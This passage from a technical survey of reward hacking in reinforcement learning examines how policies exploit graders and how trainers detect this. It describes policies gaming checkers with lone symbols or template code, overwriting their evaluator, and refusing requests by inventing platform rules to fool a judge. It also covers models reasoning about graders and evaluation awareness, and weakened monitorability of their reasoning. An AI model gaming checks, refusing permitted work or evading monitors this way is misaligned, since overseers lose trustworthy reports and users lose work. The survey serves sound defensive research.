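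| JURY-RL | 35.40 | 31.85 | 43.90 |
| True answers | 35.56 | 31.53 | 43.90 |

JURY-RL came within 0.2 points of training on true answers for the smallest model and matched or slightly exceeded it for the other two. Its lead over giving no reward after a failed check was 0.7 to 1.9 points, but differences between runs or setups could easily be larger than that. The second and third rows of the table both reward the majority answer whether or not it is proved, so their scores should be about equal, yet they differ by 4.4 points for one model and 7.3 for another. Chen and colleagues attribute the lower scores to rewarding unproved answers, but the plain majority vote also rewards them, so differences between runs or setups must account for the gap.

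### Buying a few labels

A trainer could instead pay experts to answer some of the questions. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, first confirmed that wrong labels cause the collapse. When they left out every problem with a wrong majority answer, training remained stable. They then asked which wrong labels are most worth correcting, and proposed the corrective advantage gap:

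$$s=\lVert A-\tilde A\rVert_2$$

$A$ is the list of advantages that the group's responses would get with the true answer, and $\tilde A$ is the list they get with the majority answer. The gap is zero when the majority answer is correct. In the earlier group of ten, where two responses share a wrong answer and one is correct, the gap is 4.83. If the one correct response were also wrong, the true answer would give every response an advantage of zero, and the gap would be 3.16. Money is therefore best spent on questions where the policy can find the right answer but the majority answer is wrong.

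When true labels were available for 20% of the problems, choosing the problems with the largest gaps prevented collapse, but choosing at random did not. This test used the true answers to find the gaps, and in practice those aren't available before labelling. The practical version, CARE, trains two small classifiers on signals such as the spread of answers, the length of the responses and the policy's internal activations. The first estimates whether the majority answer is right, and the second estimates the gap when it probably isn't. CARE keeps the majority answers that the classifiers rate as reliable, obtains true labels for the most valuable of the other problems and discards the rest. With the same 20% budget, it consistently beat TTRL and made up much of the shortfall from full supervision. Discarding doubtful problems also removes harmful labels, so the true labels account for only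 part of the improvement.

### Giving checked answers more votes

An unreliable check can also improve a vote. Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, have a small model turn each response's calculations into a Python program and compare the program's output with the response's answer. A response that passes gets $\omega$ votes, and one that fails keeps its single vote:

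$$\tilde a=\arg\max_a\sum_i\big(1+(\omega-1)v_i\big)\,\mathbf{1}[a_i=a]$$

where $v_i$ is 1 if response $i$ passes and 0 otherwise. With $\omega=5$, two responses that pass outvote six that fail, by 10 votes to 6.

This beat TTRL in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, with average gains of 1.5 to 2.9 points per model. According to Gupta and Joshi, only 25 to 39% of the responses that passed were correct. The extra votes can still help if correct responses pass more often than wrong ones. Counting only the responses that passed worked less well because it also discarded many correct answers.

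Checking responses also gave higher accuracy than adding more votes, with less computation. On AIME 2024, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 20.0% with 16 checked responses per question and 15.8% with 64 unchecked ones, and the checked run used 60% fewer tokens. On logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, TTRL lowered accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%, while weighting the votes with a logic solver raised it to 78.5%.

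The policy can write the checking programs itself. When three policies did this, AIME 2024 scores rose from 15.8% to 16.7%, from 13.3% to 16.9%, and from 36.4% to 39.8%. Python still ran the programs, so the evidence didn't come entirely from the policy.

### Can the policy check its own work?

He and colleagues tested tool-free self-verification on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. Finding a solution takes search, but checking one takes a single calculation. The policy wrote a solution, then answered a second prompt asking whether the solution was correct, and its answer became the reward.

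The share of correct rewards dropped at around step 200, as the policy began to produce solutions that it wrongly accepted. The share then recovered and settled above one half, while the true reward kept rising. Both tested models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, solved more new puzzles than when they trained on a confidence reward. An instruction-tuned version of the smaller model improved from just over 60% to more than 80% and worked with either of two checking prompts, but the base version worked with only one.

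This result suggests that self-verification can escape the limit on voting and confidence rewards, because a calculation can show that an answer is wrong even when the policy was sure of it. He and colleagues expect such rewards to scale because a compiler or proof checker doesn't become less reliable as the policy improves. That reasoning doesn't apply directly to a policy that checks itself, since its checking can change as it learns. In *Soft-SVeRL*, the model learned to approve almost everything when it marked its own work against checklists. Self-verification on Countdown may have avoided this because each check is so simple, but a few lines of code could have done checks that simple and supplied the reward. A stronger test would use a task that no program can check and where the policy's own check might fail, such as finding the gap in a long argument.

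## Testing a grader before training and watching it during training

A trainer can find many of a grader's faults before reinforcement learning starts, using a few thousand responses and some careful marking. Other faults appear only once the policy has learned to exploit them, so the trainer has to keep testing throughout the run.

### Measuring both error rates

The trainer first samples responses from the policy on training prompts and grades them with exactly the settings the run will use, because small differences in settings can matter a great deal. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit that tested four configurations of common mathematics checkers on reference answers rewritten in mathematically identical forms. The configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers. The audit also found a checker that accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000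 or more.

An expert or a much stronger grader then marks a random sample of the accepted responses and another of the rejected ones. Suppose the grader accepts a share $q$ of all responses, a share $a$ of the accepted ones are wrong, and a share $b$ of the rejected ones are correct. The error rates are

$$\rho_+=\frac{qa}{qa+(1-q)(1-b)},\qquad \rho_-=\frac{(1-q)\,b}{(1-q)\,b+q(1-a)}$$

If the grader accepts 20% of responses ($q$), 10% of the accepted responses are wrong ($a$) and 5% of the rejected responses are correct ($b$), then the false-positive rate is 2.6%, the false-negative rate is 18% and Youden's $J$ is 0.79. The grader rejects 18% of the policy's correct responses even though $b$ is only 5%, because it rejects four times as many responses as it accepts.

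Running the grader on 200 randomly chosen wrong responses estimates a false-positive rate near 10% to within about 4 percentage points. This is enough to tell a good grader from a poor one, but the sample may contain no examples of a rare exploit. The trainer should also compare error rates across subjects, formats and levels of difficulty, because errors that depend on the response can do far more harm than random ones. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring the rates again at the end of training, when the policy's responses have changed.

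### Why test accuracy predicts training poorly

A grader's accuracy on a fixed set of responses gives some indication of whether training with it will improve a policy. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made a policy worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. Smaller differences in accuracy are much less informative. For example, a judge that used checklists was less accurate than specialised reward models on a standard benchmark, yet training with it produced better policies.

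Accuracy is part of the problem, because a grader that accepts every response is 90% accurate when 90% of the test responses are correct, even though its $J$ is zero.

The larger problem is that training changes the responses the judge grades. Suppose a judge grades 1,000 test responses with 99.9% accuracy, and its one mistake is accepting a lone "{". If the policy finds that response and GRPO reinforces it, the policy may end up writing almost nothing else, and the judge will then be wrong about nearly every response.

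### Writing wrong responses that might pass

The trainer can look for such mistakes by fuzzing the grader, which means testing it with many odd or malformed inputs. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* fuzzes checkers by automatically altering known answers in many ways, for example by mentioning the right number and then concluding with a wrong one, or by printing a program's expected output instead of computing it. The checker under test and a stricter version both grade each response, and any response that only the stricter version rejects points to a possible bug.

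In the experiments, checkers with realistic bugs planted in them accepted 83% of wrong responses in arithmetic, 87% in requests to software tools, and 56% in short programs. These rates don't estimate what would happen in training, since the fuzzer's responses were designed to trigger the bugs. The effect of each repair is more useful, and the next table shows how many of 500 wrong tool requests the checker for JSON, a common data format, accepted as it became stricter.

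| Checks in place | Wrong requests accepted |
|---|---|
| Required fields are present | 437 |
| Also: the tool's name is right | 374 |
| Also: the values are right | 187 |
| Also: no extra fields | 124 |
| Also: no repeated fields | 62 |
| Also: nothing outside the JSON object | 0 |

A low false-positive rate can be misleading if the checker can't parse the responses. The validator jsonschema accepted none of 80 wrong requests, but only because it couldn't parse any of them. Math-Verify, a widely used answer matcher, accepted 10 of 60 wrong mathematics responses. All 10 mentioned the right value without marking it as the final answer, so whether accepting them was an error depends on what the task required. A stricter checker rejected all 10, but it could parse only 76 of the set's 100 responses, while Math-Verify could parse 90.

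Planted bugs were also easy to find by trial and error. A search using only the rewards found an exploit in the arithmetic checker within two attempts in 94 of 100 trials. A simple learning algorithm that chose among fixed templates reached an average reward of 0.97, although only 17% of its responses were correct. But the templates already contained the exploits, and no language model was trained, so these results don't show how often a policy would discover the bugs on its own.

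Fuzzing is harder for real programming tasks. Gupta and Joshi describe an automated attacker that tried to write wrong patches that would pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a set of bugs from real software projects. It succeeded on 18.4% of the sampled tasks in a single attempt and on 28.5% with repeated attempts. When a language model wrote better tests, 61.9% of them were defective and rejected the correct reference patch. A procedure that tried out each repair in an isolated container fixed 9 of 11 exploitable tasks for $3.60.

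A trainer can remove many of the rewards for wrong answers without repairing every task. In Zhang's experiment with incomplete unit tests, 16 sampled programs per task were enough to predict where the tests would reward wrong code. Repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of the rewards for wrong code.

### Predicting which loophole the policy will find

Fuzzing shows what a grader accepts, but not what the policy will write. This is why some of the judges in Huang and colleagues' tests accepted nonsense that no policy went on to exploit. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine the two measurements. They define the exposure of a pattern $f$ as

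$$E_f=N\,\hat p_f\,\mathrm{FPR}_f$$

where $N$ is the number of responses per training step, $\hat p_f$ is the share of the starting policy's responses that follow the pattern, and $\mathrm{FPR}_f$ is the share of problems on which the judge accepts it. Exposure is therefore the number of rewards the pattern can expect to collect in the first step.

With 256 responses per step, a pattern that appears in 4% of responses and passes the judge 60% of the time has an exposure of 6.1, meaning about six responses with that pattern pass per step. A pattern that appears in 0.3% of responses and passes 90% of the time has an exposure of 0.7. Testing the judge alone would make the second pattern look like the worse problem, because the test measures how often a pattern passes but not how often it appears.

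Lyu and colleagues studied 14 known patterns, including lone symbols, gibberish, bare claims of correctness and openers such as "Thought process:". Only 19 of 174,760 responses from their policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B, matched a pattern, so they mixed the patterns into a short round of fine-tuning, with each pattern making up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They then trained the policy against one of seven judges for 300 steps. They calculated every exposure before training.

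Exploitation began in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first pattern to spread had the highest exposure in all 12, but it had the highest false-positive rate in only 6. In 5 of the runs, it was neither the pattern the judge accepted most often nor the one the policy wrote most often. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 spread in these runs.

The researchers also tested how well each measure separated exploited patterns from the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Exposure scored 0.974, the false-positive rate 0.937, and the pattern's frequency 0.847. The judge's accuracy on ordinary responses scored 0.379, worse than chance, although this comparison involved only four judges.

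One of them was the fine-tuned judge from Huang and colleagues' hacked run. It was more accurate than the original model (97.9% against 93.3%), but it accepted "{" on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original. On hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in only one.

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which the untrained policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of responses to these problems and nearly two-thirds of responses to easy ones. An accepted exploit on a hard problem was therefore often the only success in its group, and GRPO gave it about 2.6 times the advantage it would have had on an easy problem. The hard and easy problems also came from different mixes of sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference.

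A related score takes this effect into account. If the judge accepts a share $q_0$ of the starting policy's responses, the pattern's expected advantage, weighted by how often it appears, is

$$\hat p_f\,\frac{\mathrm{FPR}_f-q_0}{\sqrt{q_0(1-q_0)}}$$

Training makes a pattern more common only if the judge accepts responses with that pattern more often than it accepts the policy's responses on average. This score did slightly better than exposure, at 0.993. It requires only the judge's verdicts, while the conditional advantage that Egashira and colleagues use requires the true reward.

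Closing one loophole may not help for long. When the researchers blocked the pattern that had spread first in two earlier runs, another spread instead, only 10 steps later than the original in one case and 20 in the other. In several other runs, a pattern that the judge accepted more often eventually replaced the first one. The trainer should therefore recalculate exposure after every repair.

The method predicts only patterns that the trainer has thought to look for, and Lyu and colleagues tested it on one small policy with patterns made artificially common. Fine-tuning data may make a hack common enough to spread. Gupta and Joshi describe six models fine-tuned on data in which only 1.2% of examples contained hacking. Two began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Filtering the examples by true reward prevented this.

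Some recent judges resist the known patterns much better. Qwen3.8-27B accepted only two of the 14 test strings, on 1.5% and 0.4% of problems.

### Watching the reward during training

During the run, the trainer can keep a fixed set of prompts, sample new responses to them at each checkpoint, and have both the training grader and a stronger one grade every response. If the stronger grader is right, the difference between the average rewards is

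$$\text{proxy}-\text{true}=P(\text{accepted and wrong})-P(\text{rejected and correct})$$

Wrong acceptances and wrong rejections can cancel out in the average reward. If the training grader wrongly accepts 10% of responses and wrongly rejects another 10%, its average reward is correct even though a fifth of the individual rewards are wrong. The trainer should therefore record the two kinds of error separately.

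Huang and colleagues used 1,000 responses per checkpoint, which was more than enough to detect the collapse they observed. Grading the same responses with both graders also makes small changes easier to detect. If the graders disagree on 5% of 1,000 responses, the sampling error in the gap between them is at most about 1.4 percentage points.

The stronger grader may share the training grader's weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the errors of nine leading judges overlapped so much that together they were worth only about two independent votes. People therefore also need to grade some of the responses.

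The trainer can monitor simpler signs at every step, such as the length and language of responses, the share with no final answer, and the share that begin with the same words. These alone would have made several of the collapses described earlier obvious. The speed of a run can also be a clue. Lyu and colleagues' runs averaged 2.7 hours when a pattern took over and shortened the responses, and took at least 5.5 hours otherwise.

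Detecting slow changes requires comparing the policy's behavior with its behavior at the start of training. In Scale AI's medical experiment, the policy's responses nearly tripled in length, but the increase from one step to the next could look unremarkable. A warning sign that disappears also needs investigation, because the behavior can return. Gupta and Joshi describe policies that tried to overwrite their evaluator, failed and stopped, then tried again later and succeeded.

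A language model can help look for suspicious behaviour. In Wang, Hao and colleagues' experiment with planted biases, an auditing agent with no access to the judge flagged all six hacked runs. Detection was much less reliable for individual coding transcripts, especially when the code ran normally but did the wrong thing. It remained much less reliable even when a detector could compare ten transcripts at a time. With rubrics, the exploitation rate and the self-internalisation gap provide further checks.

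### How much an audit can show

For an audit, someone who can recognise a correct response marks a random sample of the responses that the grader accepted. If a share $e$ of all accepted responses are wrong, the chance of finding no errors in a sample of $n$ is $(1-e)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest error rate that a clean audit leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

$$e_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

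With 100 responses and no errors, the limit is 2.95%.

| Responses audited | Highest plausible error rate if all are correct | Chance of missing a hack found in 1% of accepted responses |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 74% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 37% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 4.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.004% |

A grader can still do a lot of damage if 3% of the responses it accepts are wrong. The first *DeepSeek-R1* run needed about 5.3 million verdicts. If the grader accepted half of that many responses, training would reinforce about 80,000 wrong ones. In Lyu and colleagues' main runs, patterns had collected only 234 to 804 rewards when exploitation began.

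On easy tasks, an audit of accepted responses may also find no errors even when the grader has a high false-positive rate. Suppose the policy solves 90% of the problems, and the grader accepts every correct response and a quarter of the wrong ones. Only 2.7% of the accepted responses are wrong, so an audit of 100 could find none. The trainer should also examine responses to hard prompts and any that look unusual, but should use only the random sample to calculate the upper limit on the share of accepted responses that are wrong. That limit applies only to the checkpoint that produced the responses, since the policy may learn a new exploit soon afterwards.

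### What the training record cannot reveal

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that hacking can't in general be detected from the data that training already produces, even from a record of every prompt, response and reward, along with the policy's parameters, probabilities and gradients. They assume that the grader never rejects a correct response.

The proof compares two cases with the same prompts, grader and starting policy. Every accepted response is correct in the first case, but some are wrong in the second. Training uses only the grader's verdicts, which are the same in both cases, so any training record is equally likely in either. A monitor that sees only the record must therefore raise the alarm equally often in both. If it detects hacking 90% of the time, it also raises the alarm 90% of the time when there is none.

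Even if we know that some hacking exists, the record fits both a case where a particular accepted response is correct and a case where it is not. A monitor that sees only the record will therefore mislabel the response at least half the time in one of those cases, however it chooses the label. For the same reason, no adjustment based only on the record can guarantee fewer hacks without risking fewer correct responses. This includes a KL penalty, which depends on the policy and not on which responses are correct.

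The theorem assumes nothing about what a correct response looks like, but a trainer usually knows something about it. For example, a trainer knows that "{" does not solve a mathematics problem, so monitoring format and length can catch such responses. That knowledge is much less useful when the policy writes fluent medical advice with the wrong dose. Detecting that error requires someone who knows the right dose, or another source of information about correctness.

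### Correcting the update with audit labels

Moya and colleagues get that information from audits and use it to change the training update. Let $p_G$ be the probability that the policy gives a correct response and $p_H$ the probability that it gives a wrong response that the grader accepts. The grader rewards both, so ordinary training follows $g$, the gradient of $p_G+p_H$. Let $h$ be the gradient of the probability of the wrong responses that the audits have found.

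Moving against $h$ makes those responses less likely, but it may also suppress correct responses that resemble them. The correction therefore removes the part of $h$ that points along $g$:

$$u=-\lambda\left(h-\frac{g\cdot h}{\lVert g\rVert^2}\,g\right)$$

where $\lambda$ sets its strength. Because $u$ is at right angles to $g$, a small step along it leaves the total probability of acceptance unchanged. If the step makes accepted wrong responses less likely, it must make correct ones more likely by the same amount.

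Suppose the policy has two parameters, with $g=(2,0)$ and $h=(1,1)$, and the audits have found every kind of accepted error. The correction is $(0,-\lambda)$. Under the combined update $g+u$, $p_H$ changes at the rate $2-\lambda$ and $p_G$ at the rate $2+\lambda$. Hacks still become more common when $\lambda=1$, though more slowly than without the correction, and become less common when $\lambda=3$.

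The method was tested on a Qwen2 model with half a billion parameters. The task was to replace a series of digits according to given rules, but the grader checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint earned the full reward. After ordinary GRPO, the grader accepted 99.4% of the responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when the audit covered every accepted response, and 95.2% when it covered a quarter of them.

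This test is very favourable because copying the hint works on every prompt, so a label on one response also gives the policy information about the others. Errors that differ between prompts would probably need many more labels. Auditing a quarter of the accepted responses would also be expensive outside a toy task. A 300-step run with 256 responses per step, half of them accepted, would need 9,600 audits. The guarantee requires the audits to cover all the hacks the policy produces, and wrong audit labels would weaken the correction.

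### Diagnosing and repairing a grader: Gaia2

A trainer who discovers a hack usually wants to repair the grader. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from reinforcement learning at Meta. Gaia2 tests agents in a simulated smartphone, with tasks such as finding information in a calendar or replying to an email. The grader checks every action that changes something against a list of expected actions. A program compares details that must match exactly, such as which email the agent answered, and a language model judges free text.

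The agent learned to exploit the grader on search tasks. In one example, it had to find the contact with whom the user had the most calendar events. Its message was worded as if to name the contact, but had long, convoluted template code with loops and conditions in place of the name. The grader accepted the message even though it contained no answer. The agent's template code grew more complex as training went on.

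The failure likely appeared on search tasks because the only action they require that changes anything is the final message to the user. The exact checks therefore had little to test, and the reward depended almost entirely on the judge's score for that message. On tasks that also require changing a contact or booking a cab, the agent would have had to get those actions right as well.

The fix was an additional check on the style of the message, with criteria that don't depend on the task. It could reject a block of code in a message to a user regardless of whether the code contained the answer. Froger and colleagues say this prevented further reward hacking but give no figures. A narrower fix, such as rejecting that kind of template, might have led the agent to use another kind.

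Other tests of the grader show why such a failure is hard to anticipate. The researchers altered the expected actions in ways that should or should not have changed the verdict, much as a fuzzer does, but they acknowledge that this catches only behaviour they anticipated. They also hand-labelled 450 attempts by various models. The grader agreed with 98% of the labels, and 99% of the attempts it accepted were successful. A single judge that assessed everything at once agreed with 72%, and only 53% of the attempts it accepted were successful. The grader's results are strong, but they don't measure its resistance to a policy trained to satisfy it.

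Before resuming a run like this one, the trainer should add the exploit to the grader's test set and confirm that the repaired grader still accepts ordinary correct responses. Restarting from a checkpoint saved before the exploit spread is safer than continuing with a policy that already depends on it.

### Misbehaviour beyond the task

An unnoticed hack may affect more than the task on which the policy learned it. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (Anthropic, 2025) reported that a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks also misbehaved in unrelated tests. One plausible reason is that when a policy's reasoning leads it to cheat, GRPO strengthens that reasoning as well as the cheating, and the reasoning may carry over to other situations.

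In March 2026, OpenAI reported running some of that study's tests on a version of its o3 model from before any safety training. It found no misaligned behaviour or reasoning. However, it had seen very little successful reward hacking during that part of o3's training, so the result is only weak evidence about models that have hacked their graders extensively.

Misbehaviour in released models can have causes other than a faulty grader. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results. OpenAI suspects that greater persistence at the highest reasoning settings is partly responsible. A trainer who sees similar behaviour should check whether the same shortcut earned rewards during training before blaming the grader.

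### Models that reason about their graders

A policy may also learn to think about the grader. OpenAI uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about how a model will be graded, rewarded or monitored, beyond what the task describes. In the o3 study, OpenAI found that this reasoning increased during reinforcement learning for capabilities, on both capability and alignment tests. The share of alignment-test samples in which the model said it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%, although training had included no such tests. The model sometimes searched its environment for a grader it assumed was there.

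On a task that gave the model an incentive to falsify a log, metagaming became more common while the reasoning stayed roughly the same length, so longer reasoning did not explain the increase.

Metagaming accompanied both good and bad behaviour, and it is not itself reward hacking. But a policy that reasons about how a grader works may find exploits that random sampling would miss. It may also behave well only when it predicts that someone will check, which would make tests of its behaviour less informative.

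Later safety training reduced o3's metagaming much more on one task than on another. On an impossible coding task, the share of samples with metagaming fell from 62.1% to 58.3%. On the log task, that share fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and the rate of misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI says the model may have learned to act well for the right reasons, or may have stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight.

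That ambiguity matters more with newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that written metagaming again rose slightly during training, by amounts that varied between datasets. In a simulation of internal coding work, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of attempts, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's written reasoning was also less informative to a monitor, mostly because it was shorter.

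Astra was also much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it wrote while reasoning. When given instructions about its reasoning, such as to alternate capital and small letters, Astra complied in 60.9% of reasoning texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens, and Sol in 16.1%. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on the reasoning during training.

A trainer can still search the policy's reasoning for references to graders, hidden tests and scores to decide which responses to audit. Finding none is weak evidence that the policy isn't exploiting the grader. Penalising such references could teach the policy to avoid detection, which OpenAI warns is a risk of training against written reasoning.

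## When the policy becomes more capable than its grader

A grader can work well at the start of a run and be almost useless by the end, even if its verdict on any given response never changes. In Moya and colleagues' account, the grader accepts a fixed set of wrong responses, and training changes how often the policy writes them. The false-positive rate can therefore rise because the policy has learned to trigger a flaw in the grader, as in the hacked runs described earlier, or because it has become better at the task and now makes mistakes that are harder to find.

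### Why stronger models' mistakes are harder to find

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, measured this using 15 models as both solvers and judges. Each model answered 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 problems that required reasoning about a text or a scientific question, 64 times each. Each model then judged a selection of responses from all 15, usually four right and four wrong per problem, without seeing the correct answers. The study compared error detection only on problems that every solver had got wrong at least once, so that the strong solvers' mistakes didn't simply come from harder problems.

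One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong math solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Nearly every judge showed the same trend in all three subjects. The judges accepted correct solutions from stronger models slightly more often, so their grading got worse almost entirely because they missed more errors.

Weak models contradict themselves or make mistakes that a reader can find without solving the problem. A strong model is more likely to miss a case near the start and then reason correctly from there, so each later step agrees with the one before. When another language model checked solutions for surface errors such as contradictions, it found fewer in the stronger models' solutions.

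The judges often wrote their own solution and compared the response with it, which works only if they can solve the problem. In 39% of the cases where a judge wrongly rejected a correct response to a hard problem, it had made a mistake in its own solution. On hard mathematics problems, balanced accuracy levelled off at about 65% ($J$ = 0.3) even as the judges became more capable. GPT-4o was hardly better than Qwen2.5-7B at filtering out bad responses from strong solvers.

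The experiment compared different models, not one policy at different stages of training. Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B also come from the same family and may share blind spots, which could explain part of the fall from 68% to 17%. Gupta and Joshi, whose survey covers work up to September 2026, note that nobody had directly measured the effect during reinforcement learning.

### How the usual figures hide the loss

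Suppose the same fall happens during a run in which the policy goes from solving 30% of problems to solving 80%, and the judge accepts 90% of correct responses throughout.

| | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Responses that are correct | 30% | 80% |
| Wrong responses the judge rejects | 68% | 17% |
| Youden's $J$ | 0.58 | 0.07 |
| Verdicts that are right | 75% | 75% |
| Accepted responses that are correct | 55% | 81% |
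| Advantage gap, $J/\sigma$ | 1.16 | 0.22 |

Late in training, 80% of responses are correct, so the judge's approval raises the probability that a response is correct by only about 1 percentage point, compared with 25 points early on. The gap between the average advantages of correct and wrong responses has shrunk to a fifth of its earlier size. A trainer tracking either the judge's overall accuracy or the share of accepted responses that are correct would miss the problem, because the first hasn't changed and the second has risen.

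Random grading errors would only slow the policy's learning, but when so little signal is left, a small bias towards fluent or confident mistakes could outweigh it. The trainer would also struggle to measure the problem. If an expert identified 200 correct and 200 wrong responses, the sampling error in $J$ would be about 0.07 either way, so the value of $J$ late in training would be hard to distinguish from zero.

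The medical runs in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* showed that a larger policy doesn't always exploit a judge more. The weak judge's errors in those runs may have been easy enough for policies of every size to trigger.

### When the evaluation judge fails too

The usual safeguard is to have a stronger judge recheck the policy's responses. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, describe a case in which this safeguard failed. They tested whether a judge that reasons before scoring makes a safer reward. They had OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b score about 164,000 responses to general requests on a scale from 0 to 9, then fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models to give the same scores. These small judges supplied the rewards to train three policies for up to 1,200 steps, and gpt-oss-120b evaluated the results.

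The table shows how well each small judge agreed with the evaluator before policy training (100 is perfect agreement) and what happened afterwards.

| Training judge | Agreement | Evaluator's view of the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
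| 4B, first learned from the evaluator's reasoning | 85.9 | Scores kept rising |
| 8B, first learned from the evaluator's reasoning | 89.3 | Scores kept rising |

A judge's agreement score was again a poor guide to how well it would work in training. Judges that did not reason led to reward hacking at every size, and a larger judge only delayed it. Judges that had learned from the evaluator's reasoning appeared to solve the problem, based on the measured results.

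When a user asked for an essay on personal habits, the Llama-3.1-8B policy refused and said the platform's rules forbade it. It then wrote a line marking the end of the response, added a note praising the refusal, and made up a rule against exactly this request. The policy used this strategy consistently in the 100 examples the researchers inspected. The evaluator, gpt-oss-120b, still failed to detect the trick after the researchers rewrote its instructions to target it.

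The trick also worked on a judge that had played no part in the experiment. On the creative writing section of Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 compares each response with one from Gemini 2.0 Flash, the policy scored 89.6%, compared with 89.2% for DeepSeek-R1 and 92.4% for o3. Policies trained from the two Qwen models didn't reach this level, so the result depends on the starting model.

An 8-billion-parameter Llama model is much weaker than GPT-4.1 or gpt-oss-120b. A policy can therefore fool a grader that is more capable overall if it gets enough attempts and is rewarded for each partial success. The policies' scores rose slowly until between steps 700 and 1,000, then much faster, so a trial of a few hundred steps would probably have missed the strategy.

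The small judge learned from the evaluator's reasoning, so it may have picked up the evaluator's weaknesses as well as its standards. If so, some of the flaws the policy learned to exploit in the small judge would also have been present in the evaluator. That doesn't explain the GPT-4.1 result, which suggests that some of these weaknesses are common to many models.

### Why adding judges helps little

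Combining several judges would work well if they made different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. If $k$ judges have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$ between their errors, the number of independent votes they are worth is

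$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,\bar\phi}$$

The average correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were worth $9/(1+8\times0.391)=2.18$ votes. However many similar judges the trainer adds, the total can't exceed $1/0.391\approx2.6$.

The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. On two related sets of questions, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of questions. If their errors had been independent, that rate would have been about 0.02%. Some of these questions are ambiguous even to people, but judges were just as correlated when choosing the better of two responses on a standard benchmark, where their votes were equivalent to 1.99 independent votes.

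Using models from different companies barely helped. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different families, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation and lowered the panel's effective number of votes to 1.94. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting, except for one unstable method that exceeded that on one dataset but did worse than a simple majority on another.

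*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a somewhat better figure for ten open models, the equivalent of 3.51 independent votes, with an average correlation of 0.206 between their errors. It also reports a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39 between the errors of two judges that differed only in their training seed, so training the same judge twice adds little new information.

Neither study trained a policy. The correlation would probably matter more in training, because the policy would still be rewarded for tricks that fool most of the judges, even if it no longer gained from those that fool only one in nine. A panel would therefore probably slow the discovery of hacks but not eliminate those that work on most of its judges.

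### More computation and better tools for the grader

Giving a judge more time makes sense if its mistakes come from too little reasoning. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, an 8-billion-parameter judge's agreement with the evaluator rose from 79.9 when it reasoned for an average of 43 tokens to 86.0 at 200 tokens and 89.3 at 982. Policies trained with the judges that reasoned longer also scored higher. But those scores came from the evaluator that one of the policies had learned to fool, so they don't show how much the responses improved.

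Long reasoning also takes a lot of compute when every response needs a grade. The researchers used as many machines for the judge as for training the policy, and 1,200 steps took about 120 hours on 64 GPUs.

A larger judge can help. Gupta and Joshi describe coding runs in which the best reward was 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge and 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter one. This option is unavailable when the policy being trained is the strongest model the trainer has.

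Tools let a judge measure a property of a response instead of giving an opinion on it. Liu and Wang's judge counts letters and words with short programs, so a persuasive response can't change the count. In its training examples, 58.9% of the gradings involved running a program, so much ordinary instruction following can be checked this way. This approach assumes that what the trainer cares about can be computed from the response. Formal proof extends it to mathematical arguments when someone has stated the problem correctly, but no comparable tool exists for checking the judgment in a diagnosis or an essay.

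### Retraining the grader on the policy's new responses

A grader could instead keep learning as the policy changes. *VeriFine* (2026), a system for improving models that reason about the physical world, retrains its judge when the policy's score on a fixed set of test cases has stopped rising and the judge's reward has grown faster than that score. A separate judge, built from high-quality human annotations and given reference answers, monitors for these conditions.

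The system then collects cases where the first judge was uncertain or inconsistent, or where its verdict matters a lot. It keeps both good and bad responses, because a judge trained only on failures might learn to reject everything.

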